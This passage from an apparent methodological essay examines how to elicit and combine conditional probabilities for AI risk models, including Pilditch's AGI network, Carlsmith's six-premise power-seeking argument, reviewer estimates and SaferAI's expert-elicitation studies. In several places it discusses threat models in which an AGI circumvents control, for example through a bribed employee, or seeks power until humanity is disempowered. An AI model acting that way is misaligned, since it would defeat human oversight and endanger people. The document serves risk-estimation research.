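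A forecaster who wants to know how worried to be when somebody announces an AGI needs the observational figure. A laboratory deciding whether to build one needs the interventional figure, because its own decision is not evidence about how dangerous the world is.

Only a network whose arrows run from cause to effect can supply interventional figures. Pearl points out that an arrow from fire to smoke and an arrow from smoke to fire can represent the same probabilities, but clearing the smoke does not put out the fire. The arrows in the MTAIR map show the flow of information, so they would not be enough to supply interventional figures.

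English marks the distinction with the form of the verb. Hájek (2014) discusses a well-known pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, then someone else did" is almost certainly true, since somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, then someone else would have" is doubtful. People seem able to reason in both ways. *Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005) reports four experiments in which participants made different predictions depending on whether they believed that someone had merely observed an event or had brought it about. An expert can therefore probably answer either question about AGI if the wording makes clear which one it is.

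### Causes outside the model

No table lists every cause. Pearl adds an unobserved factor to each variable to represent the causes left out. If a table lists the sprinkler and rain as causes of wet grass, this factor covers others, such as morning dew or a firefighting helicopter. An entry is an average over all these unlisted causes, weighted by how likely they are under the conditions of that row.

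The weights are easy to get wrong. Pilditch gives a 50% chance that someone builds an AGI without a strong incentive, partly because rivalry between developers might drive them to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance is 75% if there is intense rivalry and 12.5% if there isn't, and that the overall probability of intense rivalry is 60%. Weighting by that probability gives 60% × 75% + 40% × 12.5% = 50%. However, rivalry also gives people a reason to want an AGI, so intense rivalry is less likely than usual when they have no strong incentive. If its probability in that case is only 30%, the correct entry is 30% × 75% + 70% × 12.5%, or about 31%.

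In this example the observational and interventional readings differ even for a single entry. If a government removed the incentive to build AGI, say by taxing the profits, but left the rivalry as it was, the chance that someone built it would be 50%, not 31%. The two readings agree only if no hidden factor influences both the child and one of its parents.

People also tend to leave out other causes altogether. Fernbach and Darlow (2009), in *Causal Asymmetry in Inductive Judgments*, asked 180 participants about causes and effects such as drug addiction in a mother and in her newborn baby. Some estimated how likely the baby was to be addicted if the mother was. Others estimated the parts of that answer: how likely the mother's addiction was to cause the baby's (W), and how likely the baby was to be addicted if the mother was not (A). If the causes work independently,

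P(effect | cause) = W + A − W × A

because the effect can come about through the cause, through something else, or through both. Across 40 such cases, the estimates of the parts implied an average of 81%, but participants who gave the whole probability directly answered 72%. Their answers followed W alone, as if the question had been whether the cause would produce the effect. When participants reasoned from effect to cause, they took alternative causes into account and showed no such bias. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports the same pattern among medical professionals who were reasoning about mental illness, so expertise may not prevent the mistake.

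An expert who fills in the table for control circumvention should include every way an AGI could get free, such as a bribed employee, not only those that follow from its design. The catastrophe table is an exception because its proposition is that a misaligned AGI causes the catastrophe. A nuclear war unrelated to AGI does not count, however likely it is.

### Does adding a cause correct an error?

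An entry averages over the causes missing from the network, so leaving out a cause is not automatically a mistake. In Pilditch's toy example, the probability that someone builds an AGI falls from 24% to about 17% once the network includes people's incentive to build it. Pilditch calls the 24% a systematic overestimate, but the probability falls because the two networks use contradictory judgements. The smaller network puts P(built | feasible) at 80%, while the figures in the larger one imply 56%.

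If the incentive has a probability of 60%, and the chance of building without it is 5%, then P(built | feasible) cannot exceed 62%, even if people with an incentive always succeed. That is far below the estimate of 80%. At least one of the numbers has to change, but the arithmetic does not determine which. Someone confident in the 80% could keep it by raising the probability of the incentive to 88%, or by raising the chance of building without an incentive from 5% to 65%. Either change brings the larger network back to 24%.

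Pilditch could reply that the 80% is the most likely source of the error, because people who imagine a feasible AGI also imagine that somebody wants it. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how people think, and the error could just as well be in the other direction. Fernbach and Darlow's participants gave probabilities that were too low because they forgot about other causes, and asking them to list those causes would have raised their estimates.

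People's estimates of conditional probabilities often contradict their other estimates. López-Astorga and colleagues describe an experiment in which 43 people estimated P(A), P(C) and P(C | A) for unique events. One question was about the chance of a substantial decrease in terrorism over the next ten years, assuming that terrorists use a nuclear weapon in that time. In almost a quarter of the trials, the three answers could not all be right. For example, 60% for A and 90% for C given A imply at least 54% for C, so an estimate of 40% for C contradicts them. All but one of the participants made at least one such mistake. In 63% of the trials, they seem to have estimated P(C | A) by slightly adjusting their estimate of P(C).

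Leaving out a cause produces an error when that cause affects several variables in the network. In the earlier example of the two laboratories, a network without their shared incentive gives the correct probability that each laboratory starts a project, but gives a 25% chance that both do instead of 41%.

### Reversed conditionals and missing rows

The probability of A given B can be very different from the probability of B given A. In Pilditch's network, if a misaligned AGI has caused a catastrophe, there is a 93% chance that it was opaque to its implementer. If an AGI would be opaque, the chance of such a catastrophe is only 2.9%.

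Psychologists call confusing a conditional probability with its reverse the inverse fallacy. López-Astorga and colleagues note that people often infer one from the other alone. The participants who answered the question about terrorism also estimated the reverse conditional, P(A | C), which can be calculated exactly from their other three answers. Their estimates barely correlated with the calculated values.

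Experts on AI risk are especially prone to confusing P(catastrophe | opaque) with P(opaque | catastrophe) because they spend much of their time on scenarios that end in catastrophe. An expert who notices that nearly all of these scenarios involve an opaque system has learned something about P(opaque | catastrophe). The tables need the probability of the effect given the cause, P(catastrophe | opaque), and to estimate it the expert also has to consider the opaque systems that do no harm.

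The 2.9% risk of catastrophe if the AGI is opaque does not by itself show whether opacity matters, because the risk could be the same if the AGI is transparent. In Pilditch's network, the risk with a transparent AGI is 0.23%, so opacity makes a catastrophe about 12 times as likely.

People often neglect the case in which the condition is false. Hayes, Hawkins and Newell (2016) gave participants a diagnostic problem and let them choose which information to look up. Most did not look up how likely the evidence would be if their hypothesis were false. Pilditch calls this "miss rate neglect" and describes it as a failure to ask whether the outcome would have happened anyway.

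A conditional probability table makes this neglect harder, because an empty row is easy to see, but the modeller still needs to choose the number in each row carefully. The network gives a 32% probability that someone builds an AGI by 2070. It would give 23% if the modeller assumed that nobody builds one without a strong incentive.

### "If A then B"

Experts who are not used to tables may prefer to give their views as sentences, such as "if someone builds an AGI by 2070, a misaligned AGI will cause a catastrophe by then". There are at least three ways to put a probability on that sentence, and Pilditch's central values give a different answer for each:

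| Reading | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | P(B given A) | 4.9% |
| Both are true | P(A and B) | 1.6% |
| Logical conditional | 1 − P(A and not B) | 69% |

In elementary logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. The sentence is therefore true in every future where nobody builds an AGI, which is why its probability is so high. If AGI turned out to be impossible, the figure would rise to 100%. The 69% should not be reported as the danger of building AGI, because it goes up as AGI becomes less likely.

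People rarely use the logical reading when they estimate probabilities. Evans, Handley and Over (2003), in *Conditionals and conditional probability*, tested all three readings by telling participants how many cards of each kind a pack contained. One pack had 1 yellow circle, 4 yellow diamonds, 16 red circles and 16 red diamonds. For the statement "if the card is yellow then it has a circle printed on it", the conditional probability is 1/5 (20%), the probability that a card is both yellow and has a circle is 1/37 (about 3%), and the logical reading gives 33/37 (89%). Half of the participants used the conditional probability, and most of the others used the probability that both parts are true.

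If an expert gives the probability that both parts of a conditional statement are true, the network counts the probability of the parent twice. Suppose the expert agrees with Pilditch's first toy example, which gives a 30% chance that an AGI is feasible and an 80% chance that somebody builds it if so. Asked about the statement "if an AGI is feasible, someone will build it", the expert answers 24%, the probability that both parts are true. The modeller enters 24% in the table, the network multiplies it by 30% again, and the probability that someone builds an AGI comes out at 7%.

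It is less clear how often people give the probability of both parts, instead of the conditional probability, for realistic statements about causes. In *The probability of causal conditionals*, Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues ran three experiments with such statements, including one that sales of Adidas's new football boots will increase if more superstars wear them. They found that the answers followed the conditional probability. According to López-Astorga and colleagues, there was no reliable evidence of a group who used the probability of both parts instead. But López-Astorga and colleagues also analysed a different experiment, with statements such as "If Greece leaves the Euro then Italy will too". On average, participants' answers there were closer to the probability of both parts than to the conditional probability in about one trial out of three.

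Practice and wording both seem to help people answer with the conditional probability. In an experiment with dice, the share of answers that matched it rose from about 40% at the start to about 80% at the end. In another, with playing cards, participants thought aloud about the probability that "if Paolo has the 8 then he has the 3". They immediately rearranged the question: supposing that Paolo has the 8, how likely is he to have the 3? Putting the condition first, outside the question, makes it clearer that the expert should assume it is true.

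## Chains of premises and the dispute over multiplying them

Conditional estimates get harder to give as the number of suppositions grows. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI has six premises, and the estimate for each supposes that all the earlier ones are true. To estimate the sixth, the reader has to imagine a world in which five uncertain things have already happened. The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. All six premises have a 2070 deadline.

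| Premise | Claim | Probability given all earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
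| High-impact failure | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published these figures in April 2021 and gave a total of more than 10% a year later. Small changes to the estimates are enough to reach that total. If the first five each rise by about a seventh, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, the product is 10%. Changing disempowerment alone would mean raising it from 40% to 78%. Carlsmith mentions thinking about a higher figure for disempowerment in a reply to *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a critical review by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk. The reason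 is that a world with a trillion dollars of AI damage may have more than a 40% chance of ending in full disempowerment. With low-end and high-end estimates for every premise, Carlsmith's total runs from about 1% to about 40%.

### Why the multiplication is exact

The last column of the table uses the chain rule. For three propositions, it is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

To see why it holds, replace each conditional probability with the ratio it must equal:

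P(A) × [P(A and B) / P(A)] × [P(A and B and C) / P(A and B)]

P(A) and P(A and B) cancel, leaving P(A and B and C). The derivation assumes nothing about independence or causation. It works for any number of propositions in any order, as long as each factor is conditional on all the propositions before it.

Pilditch has a different view. In *AI X-risk integrating on the shoulders of giants*, a version of the 2022 analysis, Pilditch accepts that multiplying such estimates is an application of the chain rule, but argues that it implicitly assumes "unitary causation", in which each effect has a single cause. Pilditch's own network is a good test of this, because it has several shared causes. Its tables imply these seven numbers, each conditional on all the ones before it:

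65% (viable design) × 65% (feasible build) × 20% (susceptible system) × 68% (misaligned goals) × 69.4% (control circumvention) × 68.2% (build) × 57.9% (catastrophe) = 1.58%

The full network gives exactly this answer. The conditional probabilities already include the effects of the shared causes. For example, supposing that an AGI has misaligned goals raises the probability of system blindness, one of the shared causes, from 40% to 47%, which raises the probability of control circumvention from 68% to 69.4%.

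So Pilditch's objection is mathematically wrong, but it has some merit as a point about how people make estimates. Hardly anyone estimating the probability of control circumvention will reason that misaligned goals suggest the implementer doesn't understand the surrounding system. With a network, experts answer simpler questions and the calculation accounts for this link. The network can also be used to calculate how much safer a transparent AGI would be, which is impossible with the seven numbers above because a chain gives only the probability that all its propositions are true.

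A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, such as a catastrophe without a strong incentive. If Pilditch's network excluded that route, as Carlsmith's premises do, its estimate would fall from 1.58% to 1.46%.

### The charge that long chains give low answers

The best-known criticism of these chains concerns how people assign the probabilities in them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote the piece, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

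Yudkowsky thinks the main mistake is to judge the later stages from today's point of view instead of assuming that the earlier stages have already happened. Even people who know this tend not to adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one. People also overlook ways for an event to happen without passing through every stage. And they avoid probabilities near 100%, so listing enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

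The Trump example is weaker evidence than it looks. As well as knowing that Trump had passed four stages, the traders knew how large his victories had been and which rivals had dropped out, and some of the gap between 25% and 74% must come from this extra information. Yudkowsky also picked a forecast that had gone wrong, and an example picked that way cannot show how often such forecasts go wrong.

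The mechanism is real, though, and a made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose six premises all depend on whether governments and companies handle AI well or badly, and the two are equally likely. Each premise has an 80% chance of being true if they handle it badly and a 20% chance if they handle it well. Before any premise is known to be true, each has a probability of 50%, and multiplying the six gives 1.6%. But each premise that turns out true makes bad handling more likely, so the correct conditional probabilities are 50%, 68%, 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%. Their product is 13%, eight times as high. A forecaster who raises each probability only half as far above 50% as they should gets 5%.

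Soares argues against Carlsmith that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their answer will drift towards 1 in 2^n, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worries that it is mostly a product of this habit. He adds that if the future has already matched the first stages of someone's story, the story was probably right about something, so the later stages deserve much higher probabilities.

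Soares estimated both a short and a long version of the argument himself. For the three-premise version, he chose 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-premise version, he chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He takes the drop as a sign that he had not fully corrected for the fallacy either. But rounding could explain the whole difference, because he chose the six figures to the nearest 5 points, and adding 2.5 points to each of the four below 100% also gives 77%.

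Soares also points out that people can break survival into stages. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), its chance of survival is only 22.5%. Soares offers these figures as an illustration and does not endorse them. Carlsmith replies that the result depends on needing all three, which is far from certain, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem.

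### Replies to the charge

Yudkowsky's most extreme example of the fallacy was Jeff Kaufman's long list of probabilities about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman replied that every probability on the list was conditional on nothing having gone wrong earlier, and that the alternative routes people had suggested seemed much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy.

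Another participant in the discussion doubted that anyone could properly condition about 30 events on each other. By Kaufman's figures, freezing and storage had only about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, one explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would make it more likely that somebody would develop the technology for revival. An estimator would have to look for such explanations at every step.

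Carlsmith saw the problem coming. The original report warns that people may not update enough on earlier premises and may be reluctant to give high probabilities, and an appendix offers the three-premise version that Soares used:

65% (timelines) × 35% (alignment difficulty) × 20% (misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe) = 4.6%

This is close to the 5.1% from six premises, but it is not an independent check, because Carlsmith tried to make the versions agree. The shorter version should give a slightly higher total, since it does not require strong incentives and so covers every scenario in the longer one. Carlsmith rounds both to 5%.

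The 35% shows how dropping a premise changes the estimates that remain. Carlsmith gives alignment difficulty 40% if there are strong incentives, and thinks it less likely without them, because fewer misaligned systems would then look attractive enough to deploy. As strong incentives have a probability of 80%, the two versions together imply a figure of 15% for the case without them:

80% × 40% + 20% × 15% = 35%

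In the replies to Soares, Carlsmith argues that some claims do have many parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, the right response is to consider each part and multiply the probabilities. The skill is in dividing an argument into as many parts as it really has. If a common factor makes several premises more likely, Carlsmith thinks a good formulation should make that factor a premise. A Bayesian network does this by representing the factor as a common cause. In the made-up example above, experts could estimate the 80% and the 20% directly, and the network would calculate the rising sequence from 50% to 80%.

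How much this matters for Carlsmith's argument depends on how strongly the premises are related. Carlsmith sees little connection between how hard alignment is and either when APS systems arrive or how well society responds. The best common factor Carlsmith can find is that pessimists such as Yudkowsky are right about AI in general. If that is the common factor, each premise that comes true should increase one's trust in the pessimists and so raise the probability of the next premise.

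Too few stages can also mislead, as Carlsmith points out, because a short list can hide how many things have to happen. The last step of the three-premise version combines high-impact failure, disempowerment and catastrophe. Someone with no firm opinion might give this step a modest-seeming 50%, which is equivalent to giving each of the three parts about 79%. Defaulting to 50% makes the final estimate too low when the chain is long and may make it too high when the chain is short.

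Lists of alternatives have the opposite bias, so they are not a neutral remedy for the multiple-stage fallacy. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses arguments in which any one of several events would be enough to produce the outcome. If someone lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a cautious-sounding 10%, the chance that at least one occurs is 65%.

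### How far the reviewers differed

Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked, asked outside readers to review the report and estimate each premise. Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, collects the responses, including several that arrived later. The totals range from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Soares. Five of the reviews show how the differences arise:

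| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failure | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
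| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrive at 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubts that APS systems will be possible by 2070 but expects serious damage if the first three premises are true. The engineer is almost sure that the systems will be possible but thinks people will probably prevent serious damage.

The products of Kokotajlo's and Thorstad's estimates differ by a factor of about two million. Alignment difficulty contributes a factor of 750 and disempowerment a factor of 190, while the other four premises together contribute a factor of only 14. The two reviewers hardly disagree about timelines, so debating when AGI will arrive would do little to resolve their disagreement.

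Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%. He shares the worry about multiple stages and also gives some weight to other pessimists' views. For most of the other reviewers, the overall estimate is close to what their premises imply, so it does not show what they would have said if asked directly.

Some reviewers did not accept the decomposition. *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* fits a distribution to the reviewers' estimates, but has blanks where reviewers were reluctant to use Carlsmith's premises. A second anonymous reviewer gave no figure for alignment difficulty and objected that the framing ignores links between catastrophes from misaligned AI and those from human misuse. Lifland gave estimates for all six premises, but objects in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the argument is about avoiding catastrophe,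 when it should be about reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thinks this may have led everyone, including Carlsmith, to underestimate the risk.

A later survey, *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023), reports the median estimates of a group of superforecasters. They gave 80%, 90% and 58% for the first three premises, all higher than Carlsmith's figures, but only 25%, 5% and 40% for the last three. The product of these medians is 0.2%, while the median direct estimate for all six premises together was 1%.

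This fivefold gap is what Yudkowsky and Soares would predict, but it could also come from the use of medians. Suppose three forecasters consider two premises. One gives 80% and 10%, another 10% and 80%, and the third gives 10% for both. Their products are 8%, 8% and 1%, with a median of 8%. The median for each premise is 10%, so multiplying the medians gives 1%, even though no forecaster has made a mistake. A fair test would compare each person's product with the same person's direct estimate. The survey included a question for the superforecasters on whether their two figures differed, and in which direction.

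### Conditioning only on the previous step

Carlsmith's last premise has five conditions, and the last step of a ten-step cyberattack would have nine. To avoid this, Murray and colleagues asked for each step's chance of success given only two things: success at the previous step, and the AI system's score on a benchmark, a standard test of its abilities. Write Sk for success at step k and b for the benchmark score. Their calculation is

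P(S1, ..., Sn | b) = P(S1 | b) × P(S2 | S1, b) × P(S3 | S2, b) × ... × P(Sn | Sn−1, b)

The third factor in the chain rule would be P(S3 | S1, S2, b), and each later factor would add another condition. The two calculations agree if an attack can succeed at a step only after succeeding at all the earlier ones. Every attack that succeeds at step 2 has then also succeeded at step 1, so "S2" and "S1 and S2" describe the same attacks, and the probability of S3 is the same given either. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

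If an attacker can succeed at the steps separately, the shortcut may give the wrong answer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all targets have weak defences. Each of three steps works 90% of the time against a weak target and 10% of the time against a strong one, whether or not the other steps have worked. The first step then has a 50% chance of success. If one step works, the target is probably weak, so the chance that another works is 82%. If two work, the chance that the remaining one works is 89%. The probability that all three succeed is 50% × 82% × 89% = 36.5%, but the shortcut uses 82% twice and gives 33.6%.

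An expert therefore needs to know that "the previous step succeeded" means that the attack has succeeded at every step so far. The shortcut makes the questions shorter, but the expert still has to work out what those successes imply about the target and the attacker. If they picture an average target at every step, their later estimates will be too low, as Yudkowsky warns.

Every factor must remain conditional on the benchmark score because a more capable AI system may help with many steps at once. A modeller who is unsure of the score should calculate the whole chain for each possible score and then average the results, weighted by the probability of each score. Averaging each step first would lose the dependence between the steps, as happened with the two laboratories and their shared incentive.

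The shortcut is also why Murray and colleagues warn against using the networks to answer arbitrary queries. For example, the networks cannot show what happens if an attacker fails at a step and finds a way around it, which a defender would want to know before paying to block that step.

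## Asking experts for conditional probabilities

To fill in a row of a conditional probability table, an expert has to accept the row's conditions as true, however unlikely they seem, and then average over everything the row leaves open. The interviewer's choice of wording, answer scale and question order can make this easier or harder. Most of the experiments on these choices come from medicine and management research. For AI risk, SaferAI has run two studies with cybersecurity experts and published much of the detail.

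### Wording the supposition

With the condition stated first, the question for the first row of Pilditch's table for misaligned goals could read:

> Suppose that it is 2070 and a viable design for an AGI exists. Whoever deploys the AGI does not understand the surrounding system well enough to spot misuse or loss of control. How likely is it that an AGI built to this design would have misaligned goals?

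If an expert wants to give a lower probability because viable designs are so unlikely, they are estimating the probability that both the condition and the outcome are true, and the interviewer should ask the question again.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in a pilot study for *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked about criminals who have got into a large company's systems and use a language model to help create malware. The language model's safeguards might stop the criminals from getting this help, but participants had to assume full access to its abilities and estimate only the criminals' chance of success given that access. If participants lowered their answers because of the safeguards, and a modeller later multiplied those answers by the chance of getting access, the safeguards would reduce the final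 estimate twice.

The condition also needs a definition. Participants in the pilot had to suppose that a particular task was the hardest one the language model could solve. Several asked whether this meant solving it once or consistently, and at the first attempt or after several. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) specify for later work that the model solves this task more than nine times out of ten, solves easier ones too, and usually fails at harder ones. They also encourage experts to think about what else such a model could do, because criminals would not be using it to solve benchmark tasks.

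The pilot's participants also asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and how skilled they were at using language models, all of which the scenario had left open. A modeller can specify such details or ask the expert to average over them. If the modeller does neither, one expert may picture a well-defended bank and another a careless retailer, and the resulting difference in their estimates will look like a disagreement about AI.

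### Notation, scales and frequencies

*Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks* (Renooij, 2001) warns that the limits of human judgement affect any probabilities that come from experts. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013) describes a case in which the standard ways of asking failed, during work on a model to help doctors choose treatments for cancer of the oesophagus. One part of the model, a network of 40 variables for predicting how advanced a patient's cancer was, needed about a thousand probabilities. Hospital records and published research supplied almost none of them, so two oncologists had to provide the rest.

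The team first wrote each question in mathematical notation and asked the oncologists to mark their answers on a line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1. The notation confused the oncologists, and the line gave them little guidance. When they marked several answers on the same line, they tended to space the marks in a visually pleasing way. The team then tried frequencies, asking how many of 100 patients with certain characteristics would also have another. But the disease is rare in the Netherlands, and the oncologists could not picture 100 such patients. The third method used lotteries. In a typical version, the expert chooses between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds, and the interviewer changes the odds until the expert has no preference. The oncologists found many of the bets hard to imagine because the bets concerned rare or unethical situations, and the method was far too slow for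 a thousand questions.

After more than a year of this, the team designed their own method. They described each case in a few plain sentences about a single patient and asked how likely the outcome was. A vertical scale beside the text was marked with numbers and words. The words came from separate studies in which people listed the expressions they normally used, ranked them and compared them in pairs. The team calculated from the comparisons that "probable" meant about 85%, "expected" 75%, "uncertain" 25% and "improbable" 15%.

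With this method, the oncologists gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour. They said they thought in words when they were unsure and in numbers when they knew the type of case well. Oncologists avoid telling patients that anything is impossible, so these two used "improbable" for chances of 5% or less. Words alone would therefore have been risky, but the scale also had numbers, so the oncologists could mark what they meant.

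Working at this speed took the team about ten hours of preparation for each two-hour interview. The team also told the oncologists that rough answers would do for now, because it planned to find out later which numbers mattered most and refine those.

To test the network, the team entered the test results of 155 patients whose records gave the stage of their cancer. The stage with the highest probability in the network matched the record for 94 of them, or 61%. This is encouraging for numbers produced so quickly, but there were only six stages, and the team does not say how often a doctor would be right by always guessing the most common one. The result also depends on the network's structure, not only on the method of asking.

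An expert working at the oncologists' pace could supply the thirty or so judgements in Pilditch's network in about ten minutes. But the descriptions worked partly because they reminded the oncologists of real patients, and experts have no real cases of AGI to recall. The scale would also need changes, because it had little room for probabilities close to 0% or 100%, which the oncologists never wanted to give. Most of their answers were multiples of 5%. Estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on probabilities near the extremes. Thorstad, for example, gave 0.1% for alignment difficulty in Carlsmith's argument. Rounding that to the nearest 5% would make it zero, which would reduce the estimate of the whole risk to zero.

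Frequencies failed in this case but may still work elsewhere. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, recommends them in its guidance because they are closer to how people reason and experience things, even when the probability expresses a degree of belief. Whether they help probably depends on whether the expert can imagine the group. A security specialist can easily do so when asked, "Of 100 employees who receive this email, how many will click on the link?", but nobody can picture the group in "Of 100 worlds in which someone has built an AGI, how many end in catastrophe?"

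### The order of the questions

Van der Gaag and colleagues grouped questions about the same variable under the same conditions, so that the oncologists did not have to keep imagining a new kind of patient. They advised the oncologists to start with the easiest outcome and divide the remaining probability among the others. A true-or-false proposition needs only one number per row of its table, but an interviewer could still save effort by grouping questions about different propositions that have the same parents. In Pilditch's network, misaligned goals and control circumvention both depend on the design and on system blindness, so an expert could imagine each situation once and answer two questions about it, though they might simply repeat their first answer.

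Comparing rows can also help, because one comparison can replace a whole row of estimates. The oncologists began to say, without prompting, that patients with one shape of tumour were "10% worse off" than patients with another. The team took this to mean that 10% of the patients at each depth of invasion would have been one level deeper. If the four levels had probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 10% for the first shape, they would have 18%, 29%, 39% and 14% for the second.

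However, asking questions in an obvious order can suggest the answers. In SaferAI's pilot, the benchmark tasks went from easiest to hardest, and some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. The estimates should rise or stay the same, because a model that can solve the harder tasks can solve the easier ones too, but the order may have made the increases too large. Asking in random order would remove the hint, but would leave the interviewer more contradictions to sort out afterwards.

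### Finding contradictions

In *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making*, Moskowitz and Sarin (1983) compared people's conditional estimates with the rules of probability in several controlled settings and found frequent violations. Consistency depended on whether people reasoned from cause to effect or from effect to cause, and on whether one event made the other more or less likely. People contradicted themselves significantly less often when given a joint probability table.

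Such a table has a cell for each combination of the two events. Here is the earlier example of contradictory estimates, with 60% for A, 90% for C given A, and 40% for C:

| | C | Not C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54% | 6% | 60% |
| Not A | ? | ? | 40% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

The first column has to add up to 40%, but it already contains 54%, so the missing number would have to be −14%. The expert can see that the three estimates are inconsistent and choose which to change. The table doesn't show which one is mistaken, and consistent estimates may still be far from the truth.

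Moskowitz and Sarin also argue that modellers need only ask for probabilities with a single condition, because these leave little room for error in probabilities with several conditions. This would save a lot of work, but it is not always true. Suppose that A, B and C each have a probability of 50%, and that learning any one of them does not change the probability of either of the others. The probability of C given both A and B can still be anything from 0% to 100%. Pilditch's table for incentives has a milder version of this pattern. For a transparent AGI without enough power to cause a catastrophe, misaligned goals and the ability to get around control each reduce the incentive from 80% to 70% on their own, but together they reduce it to 1%.

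Another option is to ask experts how strongly two things are related. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews the research on this, because data on how uncertain quantities vary together are often missing or too expensive to collect. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports two experiments in which asking people for a correlation was more accurate than any of the five other methods tested.

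For true-or-false propositions, a correlation r can be turned into a table entry:

P(B | A) = P(B) + r × √[P(B) × (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(A)) / P(A)]

In the earlier example of two laboratories with a shared incentive, each has a 50% chance of starting a project. A correlation of 0.64 gives 50% + 0.64 × 50% = 82% for the second laboratory if the first one starts, which matches the network. But the formula requires unconditional probabilities for both propositions, and experts may have no opinion on those. Those probabilities also limit the possible correlations in ways few people would guess. If A has a probability of 10% and B of 50%, the correlation cannot be higher than 0.33, even if A always leads to B.

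Some experts do not want to give numbers. *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (Druzdzel, 2013) proposes accepting whatever they are willing to say and turning it into equations and inequalities. For example, an expert might say only that a viable AGI design is more likely than not to have misaligned goals, and that system blindness makes this more likely still. Both probabilities then lie between 50% and 100%, and the one with system blindness is higher. If every pair of values that fits these constraints is equally likely, the averages are 67% without system blindness and 83% with it. These are close to Pilditch's 60% and 80%, but their precision comes from assuming that all pairs are equally likely, which the expert never agreed to.

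### The IDEA protocol

Both of SaferAI's studies follow a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, learn what the others think and then revise. IDEA has four steps:

1. Each expert studies the material and makes a private estimate.
2. The experts see each other's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator.
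3. Each expert privately makes a second, final estimate.
4. The organisers combine the final estimates mathematically.

Having experts first estimate privately stops the most confident or senior person from setting the number for everyone. The experts then discuss their estimates to clear up the wording, share evidence and test arguments. They do not have to agree, because the organisers combine any estimates that still differ.

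For each quantity, experts using IDEA give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. For the malware question, an expert might answer 25%, 50%, 35% and 80%. Many other procedures set the confidence level in advance, for instance by asking for a range with a 90% chance of containing the truth. With IDEA, experts choose their own limits and then judge how likely those are to contain the truth, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. "Best guess" could mean the most likely value or the average of the possible values. PBL warns that people can confuse such terms even when the question is specific, for example by giving the mean when asked for the median.

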